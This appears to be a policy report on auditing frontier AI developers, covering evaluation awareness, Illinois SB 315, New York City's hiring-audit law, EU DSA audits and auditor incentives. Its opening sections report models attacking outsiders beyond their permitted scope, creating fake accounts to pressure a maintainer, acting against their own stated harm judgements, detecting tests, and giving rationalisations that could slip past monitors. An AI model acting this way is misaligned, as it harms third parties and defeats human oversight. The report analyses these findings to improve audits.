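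The team then compared this researcher with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for the researcher in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. No model showed a significant increase. A full repeat on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, found similar shifts in confidence and grading, but different people produced the largest shifts.

Reading a model's written reasoning would not reliably have exposed any of this. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their answers still shifted. (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.)

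A shift of one or two points would seldom turn a fail into a pass. The typical effect is probably smaller, because the researchers scaled up tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not. The dropped tasks tended to have clear right answers. Most of the results also come from questions about the model itself or a piece of text, rather than from dangerous tasks. I would not throw out an audit because of these results, but an auditor can easily repeat part of a test under several identities and check whether the results differ.

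### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode to find out whether better information would have stopped the model.

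Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied every response from the outside world, so nothing could reach a real person. Separately, they asked the model in the same position whether an attack would cause harm and whether the task allowed it.

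After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The attack rate fell only when the researchers also told the model explicitly not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked when they said an attack would do harm, though the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. A regulator therefore learns little about how a model will act by asking it.

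The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the July behaviour was a fluke. In each, they gave a model a permitted target and recorded whether it targeted anyone else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
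| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might do worse if the attack were easier.

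An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

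Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real life, because it may attack more freely if it believes its targets are fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, whatever the model says about its surroundings. In July, Mythos 5 had described targets who were real people as simulated.

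### The dispute over sampling real use

If models behave differently in tests, an auditor could look at how they behave in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced by random samples of real use. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026).

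Chiodo's method addresses evaluation awareness directly but incompletely, because some models' outputs describe even ordinary use as a simulation. It would also show whether a model that behaved well in the laboratory behaves equally well in ordinary use. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for harms that are new or very rare. Nobody can sample an attack that no customer has attempted yet, and a regulator would want to know about a model's skill with pathogens before anyone uses that skill.

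Anthropic's search of its own records suggests how rare serious events can be. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered outsiders' systems. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

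If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Most of these records came from tests and training, but the same calculation would apply to customer records. The targeted search worked because Anthropic already knew what to look for.

Random samples are therefore better for checking tests than for replacing them. If a test predicts that a model cheats on 1% of coding tasks, but the model cheats on 10% in a sample of real work, the regulator should stop relying on the test. Developers can start this comparison before release, using records of their own staff's work with the model. They can also build tests from real tasks, as UK AISI did when it started its replays from an actual transcript.

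### What interviews and records can add

Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, but staff can tell an auditor which documents matter. A Larkfield engineer might mention that nobody on the team trusts the network test, and the auditor can then ask for the messages where the team discussed it. Staff opinion is less useful as a substitute for testing, as METR's objections to Anthropic's employee surveys showed.

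Usage records can show that a passing test result was wrong. If Larkfield's test found that the model could not get past a network's access controls, but server logs show that it did so for an engineer in March, the auditor should rely on the logs. Internal documents can show what the published result left out, such as abandoned runs or a tester's note that the model seemed to be responding to signs that it was being tested.

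Auditors should treat the model's written reasoning with more caution. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments, always in favour of continuing. In one case it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Anthropic had found in a similar incident that its monitoring would probably not have flagged the model, because the reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An auditor should start with what the model did and treat its explanation as a claim to check.

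Preparing records for an outsider can be useful in itself. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident, which dated from January, while assembling material for METR in August.

### A rule for reading a result

A failed test is evidence that the tested version of the model, with the tools it was given, can do the dangerous task or will sometimes take the forbidden action that the test looks for. One instance is enough, provided the transcript shows that the model did not reach its score by a shortcut. A regulator can reasonably demand safeguards on that basis, but the failure does not show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

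A passed test shows only that these testers did not find the problem in this version with the time, tools and computing power they had. The result deserves more weight if the testers had at least the resources of a likely attacker and if the model behaved the same way when signs of a test were removed. UK AISI notes that its own work on whether models would sabotage safety research covered a limited number of scenarios, and that it could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested affected the results.

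Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's model can break into a hospital network. The test would expose such a model 60% of the time and would never fail a harmless one. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the model recognises the test and holds back often enough to halve the detection rate to 30%, the figure after a pass is about 15%, so the regulator learns very little from the result.

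A model's pass on a test is out of date as soon as the developer changes the model's weights, tools, instructions, safety filters or computing allowance in a way that could affect the result. The developer should repeat the relevant tests before relying on the pass again. A failure should still count against the new version until a test at least as demanding shows that the problem is gone.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Fable 5.2 provided a counterexample four days after peralice published a finding that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that somebody is testing them. Even an unchanged model needs retesting from time to time, because testers and attackers both find better ways to draw out what it can do.

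## Audits required by law and their record

METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI depended on the companies' consent, and both companies could withhold some material from publication. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier developers. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so the best evidence about what it might achieve comes from two older laws. New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the EU requires audits of large online platforms.

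### The Illinois audit duty

SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and come under the duty that April.

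The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Illinois developers must also start following a published framework on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have little conduct to examine. The first substantial reports may not appear until 2029.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but an auditor cannot compare hundreds of release dates across three sets of records from memory. The Act does not mention interviews or direct access to the models. The auditor would have a good argument for interviews, because it must assess the company's internal controls and could hardly do so without talking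 to staff.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results.

The auditor's report must contain:

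- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
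- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act does not set an assurance level, but the account of methods should let an informed reader estimate one.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may still redact it. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. However, the Act gives officials no way to demand one.

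The developer does not have to act on the auditor's recommendations, or even reply to them.

### Which duties the auditor checks

Law firms have described the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that a third party must audit developers' compliance, without mentioning any limit on what the audit covers. FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes a check on whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The first description is too broad if it means compliance with the whole Act, and FMG Law's is slightly too narrow.

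The statute requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. The same subsection also refers to materials published under "this Act", so the drafters presumably meant different things by the two terms. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk from internal deployment, and avoid materially false or misleading statements. The audit does not cover the duties on incident reports, registration and whistleblowers, which are in Sections 15, 18 and 20.

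Section 17 probably doesn't broaden the audit duty that Section 10 defines in plain words. Section 17 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if the federal law requires audits of risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. That condition is the one argument for reading the Illinois audit to cover incident reporting too. But Section 17 only sets conditions for a federal substitute, and it would be odd to expand a duty there without saying so.

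The auditor may still learn about incidents, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and Section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework. For example, if a developer promised in its framework to review its monitoring logs every day and stopped in March, the auditor should report it. But if the developer reviewed the logs, found a reportable incident and never told the state, that failure would be outside the audit's scope unless the framework also promised to report such incidents.

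### Following a framework and having a good one

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the new requirement "independent verification". The term is accurate because the Illinois auditor verifies a company's conduct but does not have to evaluate its standards.

If Larkfield's framework promised only its twenty-minute network test, and the logs showed that the company ran it on time, Larkfield would have complied. The auditor might think the test nearly useless, but the Act does not require the auditor to say so, and the recommendations it does require concern compliance.

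An auditor could raise the problem indirectly. Frameworks must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its protections before release, so the auditor can ask whether that review took place and what evidence it considered. The auditor can also ask whether the company misled the public. If Larkfield announced, based on this test, that its model "cannot break into protected networks", the statement might be materially misleading, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

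There are decent reasons to limit audits to verification. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a test took place before a release, but they might disagree on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A private firm that judged the risk, like the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, would also be doing a regulator's job without being accountable to voters. But if audits only verify, the public may still take a clean report as a sign that the model is safe.

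### The shortage of auditors

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the audit profession Illinois needs does not exist yet. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the association says there is no standard method, no class of credentialed auditors and no agreed standards of evidence.

The start date partly answers this objection, because Pritzker signed the Act nearly 18 months before the first audits are due to begin, which gives firms time to hire and train people. They will need few people, because only a handful of companies will have to be audited. As a rough guess, eight developers might each need ten auditors for six months a year, which is 40 person-years of work annually. Brundage and colleagues thought that limited audits were already possible in January 2026, and that more demanding ones could follow within months with investment.

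But the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them are also the people developers most want to employ. Time alone will not produce a common auditing method either. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not give any state body the job of setting them. The standards for auditing company accounts cover planning, evidence and documentation. Those parts would carry over fairly well, but the standards do not help an auditor decide whether a model was hiding its abilities.

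### External evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have qualified outsiders test each model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests, but the EU does not require a yearly audit of frontier developers. The outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time.

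A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe as an earlier model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable. The second is when the developer started looking early but could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report why it used no outside evaluators.

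An EU signatory can cite the shortage of auditors as an excuse, but an Illinois developer breaks the law if it goes without an audit, even if every competent firm turned the work down. The European exception is practical but open to abuse, because a company could advertise a badly paid job at short notice and report that nobody suitable applied. Officials at the AI Office would have to judge whether the company had searched seriously.

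The two examinations also differ in what they check. A European evaluator tests what a model can do. An Illinois auditor checks how the company makes its decisions and is not required to test the model's capabilities. A developer that operates in both places will eventually undergo both examinations.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to score or sort job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results on its website, and notify applicants.

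The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested compliance with the law about four months after it took effect. They trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask for corrections.

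| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the software's score is the only thing considered, outweighs every other factor, or is used to overrule people's conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and have different duties because of how their managers say they use it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

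Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is hiding a bad result.

Some employers probably were hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work* and heard that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This made financial sense because the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff win much more in a discrimination case.

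Auditors were not especially scarce. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 firms. The audits were often poor. At least one used randomly generated applicant scores. An employer could lawfully post an audit based mostly or entirely on other companies' data. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool.

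Missing data caused the most trouble. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, giving a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. If all 50 advanced instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that it is extreme to assume all the unknown applicants belong to one group and have the same outcome. Under the milder assumption that unknown applicants resemble the known ones, the figure was 28%.

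The law permitted most of these defects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received few. Operators at the city's public hotline misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff, and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

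The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

City officials had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. They therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply and missed those that had published nothing. An auditor who let Larkfield choose which files to review would make the same mistake.

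*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. The department refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It had barely looked for violations, so the lack of evidence proves little. Timko and Schmidt wrote the article for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

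### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report must include recommendations. The company then publishes its own report on how it responded.

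The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. Auditors had assessed the services against a list of 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. All the reports except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the results of the second round, in which 23 services were due to report. Nineteen received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. A second pornography site and Temu had not published their audits by early December 2025.

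This sounds like near-universal failure, but the conclusions on individual obligations were mostly favourable, as figures from KPMG (2026) show:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible because one failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 80 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would pass them all less than 1% of the time. A regulator therefore learns little about a platform from the overall opinion and has to read which obligations the platform failed.

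The percentages also add up to 100 in both years, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. This omission matters because auditors have tended to withhold conclusions where the European Commission was already investigating the platform. KPMG notes that the investigations still constrained overall conclusions in the second round. An auditor may reasonably not want to prejudge an official case, but an audit can then be least informative about the most serious allegations.

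FTI Consulting, which audited X, was an exception in giving relatively critical opinions, including on obligations that the Commission was investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The article questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits when it enforces the law.

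*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities spent a year going through the audits and the platforms' own risk assessments to identify the risks that came up most often. This is a sensible use of a large set of similar documents, but it is closer to research than to enforcement. In X's case, the Commission had opened its investigation before the critical audit appeared, so the audit could add evidence but did not alert the Commission to the problem.

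### What Illinois can take from the two laws

| | Local Law 144 | DSA | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies it covers | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, which names the platforms | The developer at first, by applying thresholds for compute and revenue |
| What the auditor examines | Impact ratios by race and sex | Compliance with the DSA's obligations | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework |
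| Standard for passing | None | Compliance with each obligation | "Substantially complied", which the Act does not define |
| Who receives the report | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | The public and regulators | The public and two state agencies, with redactions |
| Audits published | By 18 of 391 employers in a sample | By all 19 services, then by 21 of 23 | None yet |

Who decides which companies are covered probably explains much of the difference in publication rates. The Commission names each large platform, so people know which audits to expect, and they noticed when two were late. Illinois's approach is closer to the Commission's than New York City's was. Its coverage depends on compute and revenue, so a company cannot escape the law by describing its decisions differently. The state must also publish a list of registered developers, which anyone can compare with the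 published audits.

However, the list will contain only companies that have registered. A developer that estimates its training compute at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, would not be on it, and the state would have to challenge the estimate without an auditor's help. Officials should therefore spend some of their time on companies that are not on the list, which New York City's officials did not do.

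Auditors under both older laws also lack a common standard. In New York, two audits could report the same ratio from completely different data. The DSA Observatory found that some platforms had disclosed benchmarks they had defined themselves for measuring compliance. Illinois will have the same problem, because each auditor will apply the developer's own framework.

The phrase "substantially complied" will cause problems sooner. Suppose Larkfield followed its framework in 39 of 40 releases, and the exception was its most dangerous model. One auditor might find that Larkfield substantially complied, while another might find that it didn't because of that single breach. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audit laws include public guidelines for turning detailed findings into an overall judgement. They also recommend a central archive of audits, a standard format, and a rule against replacing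 old reports with new ones, because employers in New York often overwrote the previous year's audit at the same web address.

Illinois will receive a copy of every report, so it could create such an archive at little cost. Its emergency management agency could also publish guidance before 2028 on how auditors should weigh a breach involving a company's most capable model. The Act requires neither, and the agency would first need staff who could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

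## Who pays for, selects and supervises auditors

Illinois forbids a developer from paying its auditor based on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to be lenient. X used the same freedom under the EU's Digital Services Act to replace an auditor that had criticized it.

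A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Larkfield and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor about $400,000:

0.4 × 5 × $200,000 = $400,000

If a regulator caught softened reports only 2% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. If it caught them 20% of the time, a penalty above $2 million would be enough. If Larkfield had no power to replace the auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting honestly. Researchers in India tested changes of this kind on real auditors.

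### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, the rules required the state to recertify auditors every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the state strike off anyone who filed a false report.

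The audit system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules:

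- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

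Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The percentages below are approximate, and those in the first two rows are the researchers' regression estimates.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
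| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |

Auditors under the old rules seem to have invented many readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. About a third of their passing results were false, assuming they never failed a clean plant. Under the new rules, the share was about 8%. The gap between reported and actual compliance shrank by about 80%.

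Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator mostly acted against extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

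The result for pollution is less certain than the result for false reports. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The researchers give good reasons to believe those readings, including the plants' past violations.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had some effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

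### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors were certified, rotated and subject to penalties, but they still misreported when the factory they audited was paying them. AI auditors would probably respond to incentives in the same way, so certification and rotation alone are unlikely to keep them honest.

A pool would also be affordable. New York already charges registered developers for the office that supervises them, and a similar levy could pay for audits. If eight developers each needed a $2 million annual audit, the pool would cost only $16 million a year.

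The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. A technician can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same gas with the same instrument, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and companies seldom make standard claims that anyone could falsify.

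Cotra's objection applies to some parts of an audit much more than others. A second auditor can check the dates in Larkfield's server logs, recount its computing hours or rerun a test on a stored copy of the model. A regulator could recheck those parts of every audit. Rechecking a 20% sample of whole audits would make little sense with eight developers, because it would cover only one or two audits a year.

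Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm on matters of judgement. Without a true answer to compare with, the regulator would have to reward agreement with a second auditor, and both auditors would learn to give the conventional opinion. Planting a problem might be a better test. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could arrange with Larkfield to leave one release off the list it gives the auditor, or to supply a model trained to hide a known ability.

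Random assignment would also need to change. A new auditor needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, so a regulator should probably assign each auditor to the same developer for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial audits for the same reason. The compliance rate in Gujarat barely changed, which shows that an honest report would change a developer's behaviour only if somebody acted on it.

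### Four ways to arrange an audit

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who owns the findings | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | The company | The company, apart from what the law or a contract requires it to release | The auditor softens findings to keep the client |
| Regulator assigns and a pool pays | The regulator | The regulator | Too few qualified auditors, or collusion between auditors and those who check them |
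| Government staff audit | The government | The government, which may keep them secret | Staff lack expertise, act slowly or face political pressure |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | The company, unless a law protects their access | Depends on the contract | Evaluators come to depend on the company's goodwill |

Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, is the standard example of an auditor with too much to lose by displeasing its client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. An auditor that sells safety consulting or AI products to the developer it audits would have a similar conflict of interest.

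The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. For years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balances directly with the bank that supposedly held much of the money. Changing who paid EY might not have prevented this, because an auditor paid from a pool could have accepted the same documents. An auditor of an AI developer would make a similar mistake if it let the developer select the logs.

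The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company's own employees check its work. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification on its behalf. Boeing did not fully explain to the FAA how new flight-control software could push the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with this role reported undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over who could do this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with it.

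Government auditors avoid the commercial conflict of interest but don't always act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to fix them.

The best argument for government audits of AI is that officials can demand evidence and use classified information, for example about biological weapons. The main drawback is that few governments employ enough people who understand frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. An August 2026 article in Fortune adds that outside verification could make severe AI risks insurable by giving insurers a trusted basis for estimating them, which they currently lack.

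A government can also divide the work between outside testers and a regulator. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties test models and that a government agency have the power to block or withdraw dangerous ones, The Decoder reported. He cited the FAA as an example to follow. The proposal makes sense if the agency can check the testers' work, which the FAA did too little of when it certified the 737 MAX.

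### Auditing the auditors

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. It is a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Its funding comes mostly from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

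Every audit firm in this market must register with the PCAOB. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They review some audits that look risky and others chosen at random. They read the auditor's files, question the staff, and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not repeat the whole audit.

The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in particular audits, without naming the audited companies. It keeps its criticism of a firm's general quality controls confidential for a year, and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problems. It can also fine a firm or bar it from the market.

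In 2023, inspectors found at least one significant deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. A deficiency means the auditor signed off without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. The figure overstates the problem across the whole market because inspectors deliberately look for risky audits. Even so, trained auditors with detailed standards still often fall short two decades after the reform.

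Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They hope this structure would let it move faster than a government department. But its inspectors would at first have to decide what a competent AI audit looks like, whereas PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with a large body of accounting rules.

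Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would license verifiers, but each developer would still choose and pay its own. The official would therefore have to watch for verifiers that win customers by being lenient.

### Accreditation, cooling-off periods and legal protection

Accreditation certifies that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues recommend several tiers of accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to test a developer's computer security without qualifying to judge its work on biological risks. This would help a small group of specialists enter the market. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

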